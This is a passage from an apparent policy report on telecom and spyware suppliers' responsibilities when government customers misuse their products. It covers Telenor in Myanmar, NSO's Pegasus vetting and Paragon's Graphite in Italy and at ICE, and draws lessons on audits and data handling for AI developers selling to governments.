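In April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit, filed a class action in Norway over the records Telenor handed to the junta. It claims about 9,000 euros per customer. The alleged harms include the execution of Phyo Zeya Thaw, an opposition politician whom the regime hanged in 2022. A district court agreed on 17 September to hear the case, which covers at least 1,253 people and 130 million Norwegian kroner in claims, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Affected customers belong to the class unless they opt out, so people still living under the junta do not have to come forward to join.

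Two days before that decision, police raided Telenor's headquarters. Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, suspects the company of aiding crimes against humanity by repeatedly giving customer data to the regime between the coup and the sale. PST, the security service, suspects it of breaking sanctions law by including surveillance equipment in the sale without the foreign ministry's permission. Telenor is now formally a suspect under Norwegian law, but prosecutors have not indicted it and no individual is under investigation. PST initially saw no reasonable basis for investigating, but the national prosecuting authority sent the case back.

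In October a former customer complained to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Norway follows the European rules it has accepted. Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026) reports that he accuses the Norwegian authorities of failing to protect his personal data during the sale. The police investigation was still open in late November, according to Flamman's *Telenor lämnade Myanmar*.

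### Telenor's defence and its critics

Telenor told Reuters that it "had no real choice," according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Its employees risked prison, torture or execution if they disobeyed. Myanmar's law required operators to supply records, while sanctions barred Telenor from activating interception, so it could not lawfully satisfy both the junta and Europe. If PST is right, the sale that Telenor presents as its way out of this conflict violated the same sanctions.

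The contact point accepted that the danger to staff was real, but doubted that it always outweighed the danger to customers, as Telenor's rule of putting employees first implied. It also said Telenor could have helped in ways that didn't require anyone to defy a soldier, such as advising people at risk on how to protect themselves. Telenor (2025) answered that no employer can give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk, and complained that the contact point had ignored confidential evidence. The contact point had refused to accept anything it could not share with the complainants, but conceded that Telenor's risk assessments might have changed some of its conclusions.

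The hardest question is whether Telenor should have deleted all sensitive data before the sale. The claimants' lawyer, Jan Magne Langseth, argues in SOMO's *Telenor faces legal action over human rights abuses in Myanmar* that it should have. Telenor replies that the data was stored in places under martial law, that erasing so much would have taken a long time, and that the military would probably have noticed and could have recovered it. Employees could have faced execution without trial. Telenor has the stronger argument about the period after the coup, because no company should ask a technician to wipe a server while soldiers control the building.

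But Telenor itself had let so much data build up in a country where the army still held most of the power. Telenor points out that planning an exit before entering a country became a formal part of human rights frameworks only in 2022 and 2023, and the contact point left open whether the earlier guidelines strictly required such planning. Still, the OECD had already asked companies in its 2018 guidance to consider the harm that leaving might do.

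Telenor's own review, supported by a law firm, reported broad agreement among workshop participants that the sale was the best available outcome. The participants had worked on the exit, so their agreement is weak evidence. Tønnesson called for an independent external review instead.

### Telia's slower exit

Telia, a Swedish telecoms company, left a group of markets it called Eurasia under very different conditions from Telenor's. It announced its withdrawal in 2015, during a bribery scandal over its entry into Uzbekistan, which it settled with American, Dutch and Swedish authorities in 2017 for roughly 965 million dollars. With no army setting it a deadline, it sold the businesses one at a time until 2020. Its Tajik operator went to the Aga Khan's development fund, but its Azerbaijani and Uzbek operators went to state bodies and its Kazakh one to the state-controlled national telephone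 company. Having more time spared Telia a crisis, but its networks in those three countries still came under government control.

### What Telenor needed to settle before entry

Telenor could have kept less data, which the contact point listed among the steps the company could have considered early on. A phone company needs call records for billing and may be legally required to keep them for a time. But if Telenor had kept records for a shorter period, it would have handed over less data in response to each request and passed less on to the buyer.

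Telenor also needed a way to delete records that did not depend on an employee's courage. If a system erases old records every month from the first day of business, employees don't have to defy a new regime to get rid of them. An instruction to start erasing after a coup looks like sabotage. The regime could still order the company to stop the monthly deletions, but it would then have only the most recent records.

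A veto over the buyer, which the junta had and Telenor did not, would have been harder to secure. Telenor could have tried to make M1 promise not to pass the majority stake to anyone without Telenor's consent, and then cancelled the sale when Shwe Byain Phyu appeared. But cancelling would have left its foreign staff stuck in Yangon and the interception deadline still in force. A veto is of little use to a company that has to leave, unless it has already arranged protection for its staff. In 2023 the UN human rights office advised companies to plan for exit from the start of operations, including agreed compensation for employees and transition arrangements that limit harm to people.

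### What carries over to an AI supplier

A developer that runs its model on its own servers abroad starts in a better position than Telenor did. Soldiers cannot walk into its data centre, and it can delete logs without involving anyone in the customer's country. It loses that advantage if the government insists that the system and its data stay in the country. The developer should settle where they will be kept before signing, because the government is unlikely to let the data leave later.

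Data minimisation is harder for an AI developer than for a phone company. A ministry's prompts may name informants, asylum seekers or journalists, which is a reason to delete them quickly, but doing so also destroys the pattern of requests that could reveal misuse. A reasonable compromise might be to delete the text of prompts after a few weeks and keep a thinner record, such as the number and kind of requests each unit made. The developer should also keep a list of every official demand for data, stored outside the country. The claim against Telenor depends on which numbers it disclosed, and victims cannot seek compensation if nobody knows who they are.

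The developer should have the power to delete its own copies of the records, but not the state's only copy. A government is entitled to its records, and a court may later need them as evidence against the officials who misused the system.

Fine-tuned models most closely resemble Telenor's interception equipment. A developer that adapts a model to sort intercepted messages and installs it on the ministry's machines has left something "ready for use", whatever it intended. Like any installed copy, the model will keep running after the developer leaves, and it may reproduce some of its training data. If the developer instead keeps the weights and gives the ministry only remote access, it leaves no model behind for a later government to take over.

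A new operator can also take over without a sale. A security service may absorb the unit that uses the model, or the ministry may hand the work to a contractor close to the ruling party. The supplier needs the right to approve the new operator in these cases too, and exit clauses that let it withdraw if it refuses approval.

Most AI suppliers should find it easier to leave than Telenor did, which feared cutting off hospitals and banks along with its subscribers. A developer can usually close an account without looking for a buyer, unless an essential service has come to rely on the model. The developer's local employees may be in as much danger as Telenor's were. Telenor referred difficult requests to Norway, but its staff in Myanmar would have suffered for a refusal. A developer can keep passwords and deletion controls away from staff in the country, so that the government gains less by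 threatening them. But the government can still arrest them to punish the company, so the developer needs a plan for getting them out before it refuses any request.

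## NSO Group's country scores and its record of cutting off customers

NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, has many of the safeguards that Telenor lacked in Myanmar. It scores each customer's country for human rights risk, repeats its checks every year, reserves a contractual right to end the service and can switch Pegasus off remotely. For several years it also published figures on how many customers it had cut off. Even so, researchers have kept finding Pegasus on the phones of journalists and protesters, including some in countries that hold elections.

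Pegasus lets its operator read a phone's messages, track its location and turn on its microphone and camera. It can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, as Associated Press' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026) explains. NSO licenses it only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime. At the end of 2023 the company had 56 customers in 31 countries, and about nine in ten were police forces or intelligence services.

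### From outside indices to a risk level

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) gives the fullest account of the vetting system NSO adopted in April 2020. NSO's compliance lawyers first combine published indices into a country score between 1 and 100. The indices include Freedom House's ratings, the Economist's Democracy Index, Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index, the World Bank's governance indicators and Transparency International's corruption index. NSO says it uses nine sources, but it lists ten unless Freedom House's two reports count as one.

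NSO publishes neither the weights nor any country's score, so outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation. Several of the indices measure bribery, violence or the risk of state collapse. A government that keeps order and takes few bribes could therefore keep a respectable score even while jailing editors.

The lawyers then place the proposed sale in a category from A to D, with D the riskiest. They consider the type of product, where the customer may use it, what the agency does, how long the licence runs, export law and the country's standing under human rights treaties. Together, the score and the category produce a risk level:

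| Country score | Category A | Category B | Category C | Category D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate | No sale |
| 46–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated | No sale |
| 26–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated | No sale |
| Below 25 | No sale | No sale | No sale | No sale |

Until 2021 the minimum score was 20. NSO also keeps a list of 58 countries it will not do business with, and reviews the list every year.

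The risk level determines how much research the lawyers must do. They may search the local press, hire outside investigators, interview the agency and ask a local law firm about surveillance law. The general counsel confirms or changes the risk level, and a committee of three senior executives approves or rejects the sale. A committee of the board can veto any sale at elevated risk. But the chief executive and the general counsel sit on both committees, and NSO describes only one of the board committee's five members as independent.

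NSO repeats its due diligence on each customer every year, or sooner if the customer's risk plan requires it or "material changes to the customer relationship" warrant it. That wording is poorly suited to political changes in the customer's country. A law that packs the courts, for example, doesn't change NSO's relationship with the customer. The US State Department's 2020 guidance was clearer, since it told sellers to reassess after such political changes. NSO may go further in practice. It says it has ended some engagements after finding new political, legal or human rights risks, even though the customers held valid export licences, but it doesn't name those customers.

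### A customer whose score falls from 62 to 44

Suppose NSO licenses Pegasus to a police force in a country that scores 62. Over three years the ruling party takes over the courts and the public broadcaster, and the score falls to 44. The risk level rises from low to moderate if the sale was in category A or B, and from moderate to elevated if it was in category C.

At moderate risk, NSO takes "some or all" of a list of precautions, so it can, for example, require training but skip the audit. The precautions include human rights training for operators, regular signed declarations from the customer, reports from NSO's own account managers, on-site audits, limits on whom the police may target, and caps on the number and location of infected phones. At elevated risk, the board committee can also review and veto the renewal. NSO may add written operating rules requiring officers to take extra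 care when targeting journalists, lawyers, human rights defenders or dissidents.

These duties have had some effect. According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021), the company deferred, rejected or attached conditions to every sale at moderate or elevated risk, including renewals, in the year to April 2021.

But the police force keeps Pegasus, because its score of 44 is 19 points above the minimum. The score could fall to 26 without changing the risk level again. NSO's executives could still refuse to renew the licence, but the chart doesn't require them to.

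The chart also leaves out whether a country's score is rising or falling. A country that fell 18 points to 44 in three years gets the same treatment as one that has scored 44 for decades, although the first country's government is removing checks on its own power. Most of the indices come out only once a year, so the score of 44 may already be out of date.

### What the contract allows

The 2021 report reprints some of NSO's contract terms, which are much stricter than an "all lawful uses" clause. The customer may use Pegasus only to prevent and investigate terrorism and serious crime. If domestic law defines those crimes in a materially different way, the contract's definitions prevail, so a parliament cannot widen the permitted uses by defining protest as terrorism. The customer also promises not to target people for their political opinions or for lawfully defending human rights.

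NSO's definitions still leave some room for abuse. In the 2023 report, its definition of a national security threat excludes embarrassment to the government, exposure of its wrongdoing and industrial unrest. But it includes "incitement to violent overthrow of the government", which a hostile ministry could try to apply to a protest movement. In Serbia, Aleksandar Vučić, who was president until this autumn, repeatedly claimed without evidence that people abroad had organised student protests to "destroy" the country.

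For each use, the customer must get any warrant that domestic law requires. Its surveillance procedure must also require written approval from an independent oversight authority "in accordance with local laws". In a country where democracy is declining, this safeguard can fail without the customer breaching its contract, because the judge who signs may be independent in law but not in practice.

Customers must report misuse to NSO and investigate complaints. When NSO investigates, they must hand over documents and make staff available for interview. Pegasus also keeps a log of each operator's activity, including which phones were targeted, and the customer cannot alter it. This amounts to an audit right, a contractual right to inspect records of how the product was used. But NSO reads the log only "with the customer's permission", so its main way to get access is to threaten suspension. In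 2021 NSO wrote that a refusal to cooperate "shall" lead to immediate suspension, but by 2023 it wrote only that a refusal "can" result in suspension.

NSO can carry out the threat with a "kill switch" that shuts down a customer's whole system and disconnects it from every infected phone. The customer cannot restart the system.

### How many customers NSO has cut off

| Period | Investigations of alleged misuse | Customers cut off |
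|---|---|---|
| 2016 to mid-2021 | Five in 2020; NSO gives no total for the whole period | Five after investigations, and five more over human rights concerns |
| 2021 to 2023 | 19 | Six |
| 2024 | Three | One |
| 2025 | Not published | Not published |

The number of disconnected customers had grown from the three that NSO reported to The Jerusalem Post in December 2019. In its 2021 report, the company estimated that ending these relationships had lost it more than 100 million dollars in revenue. It reported losing another 57 million dollars from the six customers it cut off after that. It also turned down about 10 percent of new business opportunities between 2021 and 2023 because of human rights concerns. Losing six customers in three years is a real commercial sacrifice for a company with about 60, and few suppliers have published anything comparable.

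The figures are hard to interpret. NSO says in one passage of the 2023 report that it ended its engagement with six customers, and in another that it "suspended or terminated" them. The difference matters because NSO can restore a suspended customer's access. NSO neither names the six nor gives their scores at the time, so outsiders cannot check whether the scoring system had marked them as risky.

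Scoring seems to have played little part in detecting misuse. In 2020, outsiders made all but one of the twelve reports that NSO reviewed, and in 2023 the company still attributed the "vast majority" of allegations to the press and civil society. NSO therefore relies heavily on journalists and researchers to notice when a customer changes, but they are among the people most at risk from Pegasus, and a backsliding government tends to silence them early.

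The 2021 report also puts allegations of misuse at less than 0.5 percent of all uses of Pegasus over three years. This is a very poor measure of actual misuse because the spyware is designed to go unnoticed by its victims. The fall in reports of misuse that NSO celebrated in 2023 is a poor measure for the same reason.

NSO's report on 2025, published in January 2026, gives neither the number of customers it rejected or dropped nor the number it still has, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. The Business & Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights conduct, asked NSO in December 2025 to answer a set of due diligence questions for investors. NSO replied with a general argument about balancing risks against public safety and answered none of the questions, according to the Centre's *NSO Group responded to investor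 guide on high-risk technologies*.

### Pegasus in Serbia

Serbia is the best test of how NSO responds to repeated warnings about one country. In July 2023 somebody sent a Serbian activist a link that would have installed Pegasus. That November, researchers documented attacks on two more members of Serbian civil society, which Amnesty International later attributed to Pegasus. In February 2025 Amnesty found that somebody had targeted two Serbian journalists with Pegasus, which its report *Serbia* (2025) describes as the third such finding in two years. Amnesty presented its evidence to NSO on 14 March 2025, and NSO replied that it sells only to vetted government users.

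The attacks continued after that letter. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) dates one infection to December 2025 and January 2026. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026), published in October, found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, was also hacked during 2026. Đokić had supported the student protests that began after a railway station canopy collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people. The finding came out days before national elections in which Vučić was running for prime minister (Smalley, *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say*, 2026).

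Investigators have identified at least 14 people targeted with spyware in Serbia this year, not all of them with Pegasus. Amnesty linked two of the infected devices to NoviSpy, a different program that it believes the Serbian authorities install on phones while their owners are in detention. Investigators can rarely establish who operated Pegasus, according to *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026). Serbian authorities have denied responsibility for earlier attacks. Another government may have been behind them, though that seems unlikely given the targets.

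If a Serbian agency is the customer, it appears to have broken several of NSO's terms. Ana Toskic Cvetinovic, head of the rights group Partners Serbia, told reporters that a reasoned court decision is required and that she knew of none, according to ThePrint. NSO says it stops any abuse it discovers. It may have investigated and accepted the customer's explanation, suspended the customer for a time, or done nothing, but its confidentiality rules prevent it from revealing which, or even confirming that a country is a customer.

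The same rules leave victims with little recourse. NSO requires each customer to run its own complaints procedure, so a hacked journalist would have to complain to the agency that probably hacked her. Amnesty International's *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* criticised the 2021 report for ignoring remedies for victims. Two years later, NSO conceded that confidentiality limits what it can do.

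Customers outside Serbia have also misused NSO's spyware. In 2021 a group of news organisations worked from a leak of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* lists documented misuse in India, Mexico and Hungary, which all had elected governments, and in Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Azerbaijan. A number's presence on the leaked list does not prove that the phone was infected. NSO may have signed some of these customers before it adopted the scoring system in 2020, but yearly renewal was supposed to apply to existing customers too.

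### What NSO can see

NSO's main defence is that it cannot see in real time whom its customers target. It says that customers operate Pegasus themselves, that the system's separate compartments keep NSO out of their data, and that governments should not share details of investigations with a private company. It compares itself to an arms manufacturer, which also cannot follow every use of its products.

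This argument has some force. No intelligence service would let a foreign company watch its counter-terrorism work as it happened, and a dissident would be no better off if NSO's employees could read her messages along with the police.

Critics reply first with evidence from a US lawsuit that WhatsApp won against NSO for using WhatsApp's servers to hack users' phones. Kirchgaessner (2024), in *NSO*, reported on court documents indicating that NSO, not its government clients, operates the spyware. Amnesty International's *Global* (2025) quotes them as showing that NSO "installs and extracts" the data from targeted phones. NSO also acknowledged in the case that it had disconnected ten customers for abuse, which is roughly in line with its published totals.

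The documents weaken the comparison between NSO and an arms manufacturer, which does not fire the weapon for its customer. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a supplier that runs the infection itself looks more like a company that contributes to the harm, and so owes the victims a remedy, than one that is only directly linked to it. The documents do not necessarily show that NSO's staff knew who the targets were, because a customer may enter a phone number and leave NSO's software to do the rest automatically.

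Critics can also argue that NSO could reassess customers without a live view. At each yearly renewal, it could demand a sample of the audit log or have an independent auditor read the log, and refuse to renew if the customer says no. Agencies would resist, and some would buy from a competitor. But that would make NSO's limited view partly a commercial choice, since NSO designed the log and wrote the contract that lets customers keep it closed.

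An AI developer that runs a government's model on its own servers has much less of an excuse than NSO for not knowing about misuse, because the requests pass through its systems. A developer in Anthropic's position with Claude Gov could more honestly claim, as NSO does, that it can't see how customers use its product, but it would lack NSO's kill switch.

### Israel's export licences

Israel treats NSO's Pegasus spyware as a defence article, and the defence ministry's export control agency must license both its marketing and its sale. The agency makes its own assessment of human rights in the buyer's country, and NSO says it has refused several of the company's applications. The buying government must also sign a declaration about how it will use the product, and NSO builds the licence's limits into each customer's system.

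This outside check has an advantage over NSO's own scoring because the officials who run it do not lose business when they refuse a sale. But they work for a government that may have foreign policy reasons to approve one. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told The Record that Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Rwanda and Serbia.

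Poland shows what the check can do when Israel uses it. Tech Policy Press lists Poland and Spain among the democracies that deployed NSO's tools. By 2021, Law and Justice, Poland's governing party since 2015, had spent years bringing the courts under political control. In November 2021, the same month the US Commerce Department put NSO on its trade blacklist, Israel reportedly cut its list of countries approved for cyber exports from 102 to 37. Poland was not on the shorter list, and its anti-corruption bureau reportedly lost its Pegasus licences.

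NSO's scoring system would probably not have produced that result. Poland was a member of the European Union and had middling or better marks on most of the indices NSO uses, so its score was almost certainly not near 25. A rule of selling only to democracies, which the rival spyware maker Paragon claims to follow, might not have excluded Poland either, because it still held competitive elections.

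The Polish case is a weaker example of reassessment than it first appears, because the shorter list came amid American pressure on Israel over its spyware industry, and it is unclear whether the state of Poland's courts had anything to do with its omission. A change in diplomatic relations could presumably put a country back on the list just as easily. NSO's customers fell from 60 in 40 countries in 2021 to 56 in 31 countries in 2023. NSO doesn't explain the drop, but the shorter list may account for much of the decline in countries.

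### The dispute over the Pall Mall Process

NSO has long argued that no single company can police governments and that the industry needs international rules. In February 2024, France and the United Kingdom launched the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort to agree on such rules for commercial hacking tools. It aims to prevent the abuse of spyware while still allowing governments to use it against crime and terrorism.

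In the report on 2025, NSO presented its contribution to the process as evidence of responsible conduct. French and British officials told The Record they had not invited the company. NSO had made a submission to an open consultation, which a British official said was neither participation nor a sign of compliance. A French official said France has an open judicial investigation into Pegasus abuses. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, wants the organisers to disqualify NSO from future involvement. Amnesty wants companies with a record like NSO's kept out until they show they are committed to reform.

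Others involved in the process want to include spyware makers with bad records, hoping to change them. Some experts also worry that a clear line between responsible and irresponsible companies would push the worst ones underground. That worry is reasonable, but the organisers don't have to take a company's word about its own conduct. They could let NSO take part on condition that it publishes how many customers it has investigated and cut off, as it did in earlier reports, and lets an outside auditor check the numbers.

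## Paragon in Italy

Both of Italy's intelligence agencies were customers of Paragon Solutions, an NSO rival that claims to sell only to democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned the editor of an Italian news site and two activists who rescue migrants at sea that Paragon's spyware had probably targeted their phones. Paragon reportedly dropped Italy as a customer within a week. Nobody has yet established who targeted the editor, partly because Paragon and Italy could not agree on who should check the logs.

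### What Italy bought

The main public source on the contracts is COPASIR's *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services. AISE, the foreign intelligence agency, signed a contract in December 2023 for Graphite, Paragon's spyware, which can read messages on a phone without the owner clicking on anything. AISE used it against terrorism, organised crime, espionage, fuel smuggling and illegal immigration. AISI, the domestic agency, had a similar contract running to November 2025.

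Both contracts banned the use of Graphite against journalists and human rights activists. Paragon also stopped its customers from targeting phones from certain countries, but Italy was not among them, so a foreign customer could in principle have hacked an Italian phone.

### A notice, a suspension and a termination

WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024 and closed the security hole on 17 December. On 31 January 2025, it notified about 90 targets, seven of whom had Italian numbers. Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of Fanpage, disclosed that evening that he had been notified. An undercover reporter from his site had recorded fascist songs and salutes in the youth wing of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, of the rescue group Mediterranea Saving Humans, also received notices.

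An unnamed person familiar with the matter told the Guardian that Paragon suspended Italy on a Friday "out of an abundance of caution" and ended the relationship the following Wednesday, after deciding that Italy had broken its terms (*Owner of spyware used in alleged WhatsApp breach ends contract with Italy*, 2025). Meloni's office denied that the government or the domestic intelligence services were behind the attacks.

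Paragon had to rely on WhatsApp's warning. *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026) cites Wired's reporting that the company has no technical way to detect misuse or disable a customer. But Paragon also says Graphite stops working after about 12 hours without essential updates, so it can presumably cut a customer off by withholding updates.

### The committee's report and the hacked journalists

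COPASIR published its findings on 5 June 2025. It confirmed that the services had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia, and found that the services had obtained the approvals Italian law required. It also reported, without challenging it, the services' argument that they had respected Paragon's contract because they targeted the two men over suspected links to irregular immigration, not as human rights activists.

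Under that reading, the ban prevents very little, because an agency that wants to watch an activist will nearly always suspect him of something. A contract that protects activists needs to define who counts as one, and the customer should not be the only party that decides whether someone does.

The committee concluded that the Italian services had not targeted Cancellato. On 7 May its members had visited both agencies and searched Graphite's database and audit register for his phone number, but found nothing. They also found no request to put him under surveillance.

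Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, published a week after the report, covered two more journalists: Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage's Naples newsroom, and a prominent European journalist who asked to remain anonymous. Apple had warned both on 29 April. The researchers found with high confidence that both were Graphite targets, and found the same attacking iMessage account on both phones. Each spyware customer normally has its own infrastructure, so the researchers concluded that a single customer had targeted both journalists, but could not identify it.

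COPASIR had not investigated Pellegrino's case, although he had announced that Apple had warned him a week before the committee's members searched the logs. It said it might look into newly reported cases later. Citizen Lab had found no trace of Graphite on Cancellato's Android phone, but this doesn't rule out its use because Android phones often overwrite the relevant records.

### Who ended the contracts

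| Date in 2025 | Who gave the account | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | The Guardian's unnamed source | Paragon ended the relationship because Italy had broken its terms |
| 12 February | The Italian government, to parliament | Nobody had terminated any contract between Paragon and the intelligence services |
| 5 June | COPASIR | Paragon and both agencies agreed on 14 February to stop using Graphite on new targets, and a decision to terminate followed |
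| 9 June | Paragon | It ended the contracts because Italy turned down its offer to help check the editor's case |
| 9 June | DIS, which coordinates Italy's intelligence services | The termination was not unilateral |

The two explanations from Paragon's side differ, but both could be true if the company announced its decision in February and the contracts formally ended only after Italy had refused the check. The 14 February agreement makes little sense, though, if Paragon had already cut Italy off nine days earlier. The agreement also seems to have let the agencies continue with existing targets.

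The dates matter to anyone who might have been under surveillance that month. A supplier can avoid this confusion by sending written notice of the broken clause and the hour updates will stop. It could publish the date even if the rest stays secret.

### The check that Italy refused

Paragon said it had offered the Italian government and parliament "a way to determine" whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. Amante's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening* quotes Italian intelligence sources who described the offer as an audit of the Graphite logs at both agencies. The sources rejected it as invasive and said they could not verify its scope, method or results. They also said an audit by a private foreign party would expose confidential data and damage the agencies' reputation with other countries' services.

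These objections are serious because the logs could identify suspected spies and terrorists, one of Paragon's founders once commanded the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, and Paragon had a commercial interest in the audit's result. Few intelligence agencies would have accepted the offer in that form, and a supplier that relies on such an audit should expect a refusal.

COPASIR said that it too had known of the offer, but had chosen to query the databases itself because it considered the two methods equivalent. Their equivalence is doubtful, because Paragon's engineers knew how Graphite stored its records, while the politicians saw only what the interface showed them. In *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025), Osservatorio Nessuno asks whether the committee was simply trusting a graphical interface. A search by phone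 number could also miss a target whom an operator had entered another way, such as by Apple account.

The committee's report contradicts itself on whether the agencies could have deleted evidence. According to one passage, customers can erase the data Graphite collected but not the audit register, which records every operation. According to another, they cannot erase the data without the supplier's help. If the first passage is right, the empty database proves little and the finding depends on the register.

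Refusing the audit also hurt the agencies if they were innocent, because they lost their best chance to prove it. Paragon gave up most of its leverage by ending the contracts. Under NSO's 2021 terms, a suspended customer might regain access by opening its logs, but the Italian agencies now had nothing to gain by agreeing to an audit.

### Auditing an intelligence agency

An intelligence agency might honour an audit right only if it is narrow. Paragon needed to know only whether either agency had targeted Cancellato between certain dates. An auditor could answer yes or no without telling the company about any other target. The contract would have to name the auditor in advance, require the agency to preserve its records as soon as an allegation arrived, and suspend the service if the agency refused.

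A parliamentary committee is the easiest auditor for a government to accept. Its members can see secrets, and voters chose them, which answers the complaint that a company is judging an elected government. But Italy's committee, COPASIR, lacks the powers of a full parliamentary inquiry and had to notify the prime minister before it visited the agencies. Cancellato said the committee never invited the targets to describe what had happened to them, according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware*. In a country where democracy is declining, the governing party may control the committee, which is a worse problem.

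Third-party engineers with security clearance, agreed on in advance by the supplier and the agency, could make a better technical check by examining copies of the underlying files instead of the screen. In 2023, the European Parliament similarly called for independent bodies to have access to the data needed to investigate spyware abuse. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, reports that neither the European Commission nor the member states have acted on the Parliament's recommendations. The state grants the engineers' clearance and can withdraw it, so the contract should treat withdrawal as a refusal.

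Tamper-evident logs reduce how much either side has to trust the other. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each log entry combined with the code of the entry before it. If someone alters or deletes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. Every day the agency sends the newest code, which discloses no names, to an outside body. An auditor who later opens the log can tell whether anyone has rewritten it. The customer supposedly could not delete Graphite's audit register, but the register sat on the agencies' own servers, and COPASIR described no outside copy of this kind.

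This technique cannot prove that the system recorded every operation. It works best when the supplier builds the log into the product and the auditor tests it before the agency starts work. Someone still has to read the log, so the technique cannot replace an auditor.

An AI developer would find the narrow question harder to write than Paragon would, because Graphite attacks a particular phone, whereas a journalist may appear in a language model's prompts under a nickname, in translation or only by job title. An auditor would have to search the stored prompts on the agency's own machines and report how many were about people the contract protects. An easier first step would be a monthly count of high-risk prompts, which a monitoring tool like the one on Claude Gov could produce without showing the developer any text.

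### What prosecutors have found

Italian prosecutors have since cast doubt on the committee's conclusion about Cancellato. Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2026) report in *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm* that the prosecutors independently confirmed that his phone was hacked. The hack happened in late 2024, at the same time as two activists were hacked, which suggests a single "infection campaign".

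The Italian services have admitted using Graphite on Casarini and Caccia. A foreign customer could have hacked the editor at the same moment by coincidence, but that is now harder to believe. The finding does not establish who hacked him, and prosecutors were investigating persons unknown in March, according to Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026). They had heard the directors of both agencies as witnesses.

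Paragon had offered to examine Italy's logs, but it has not helped Italian prosecutors much. *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that prosecutors sent the company requests through Israel and that it had not answered by June 2026. The Israeli authorities may be responsible for some of the delay. Contracts should require both the supplier and the customer to keep evidence and give it to a court. Rijtano reports that, of the five European countries she examined, only Greece had a spyware case that had led to a criminal conviction by November.

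### What a list of approved democracies leaves out

Paragon approved Italy as a country, but the problem was how its agencies chose their targets. The services began watching Casarini in 2019 under Giuseppe Conte and continued under Mario Draghi and Meloni. A review prompted by a change of government or a falling democracy score could easily have missed the problem. The important change for Paragon came in September 2024, when a senior official in Meloni's government authorised the use of Graphite against Casarini.

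Paragon would have learned more from Italian law than from Italy's democracy rating. An Italian agency needs approval from a senior prosecutor to intercept live messages, but to copy messages already stored on a phone, it needs only the approval of the prime minister or a delegated official. COPASIR questioned this rule because the Constitutional Court held in 2023 that stored messages are correspondence, which the constitution protects. Paragon could have required a prosecutor's approval for both kinds of operation as a condition of sale.

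The list still has some value. Italy has prosecutors willing to question the heads of its intelligence services, and journalists who can publish that they were hacked. Victims in an authoritarian state would have had neither. But these protections work mainly after abuse has occurred, and in Italy they have not yet led to a conviction.

### The contract with US immigration enforcement

Paragon's other well-documented customer is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE signed a $2 million contract in September 2024. The Biden administration froze it within weeks to check whether it complied with a 2023 executive order restricting the government's use of commercial spyware.

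The Trump administration lifted the freeze in August 2025. By then, Michigan Public (2026) reports, an American private equity firm had bought Paragon and merged it with another company, REDLattice. Quintin, a technologist at EFF, cited reports that American ownership let ICE avoid the order's ban on foreign-controlled spyware. The customer's own government had ordered the review, and the change of owners and administration ended it.

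Paragon described its conditions in documents that 404 Media obtained by suing ICE and quotes in *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*. The company wrote that it sells only to agencies from a list of approved places (ICE blacked out the word) whose "commitment to democracy, human rights, and the rule of law" has passed its checks. It also promised that a dedicated team would help customers in "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution". This promise undermines the ethical one, because the Italian targets came to light through exposure by WhatsApp, Apple and Citizen Lab.

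The documents also offer Graphite to support immigration and customs enforcement. The Italian services had argued that the ban on targeting activists did not apply because the people they targeted were suspected of immigration offences. An immigration agency could make the same argument about almost any activist who helps migrants.

ICE closed out the contract on 20 January 2026. But in April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told lawmakers that he had approved the use of spyware against fentanyl traffickers. In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner (Delmarva Public Media, *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions*, 2026). The department would not clarify whether ICE still had access to Paragon's tools.

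In July 2026, the Senate's homeland security committee published a letter in which its senior Democrat, Gary Peters, asked whether ICE had used Graphite inside the United States and against whom (HSGAC, 2026). His staff had been asking for a briefing since December 2025 without a substantive reply. Paragon may soon have to disclose more about its business. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reports that REDLattice plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of this year.

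## Sandvine and Cellebrite: leaving whole countries and stopping single agencies

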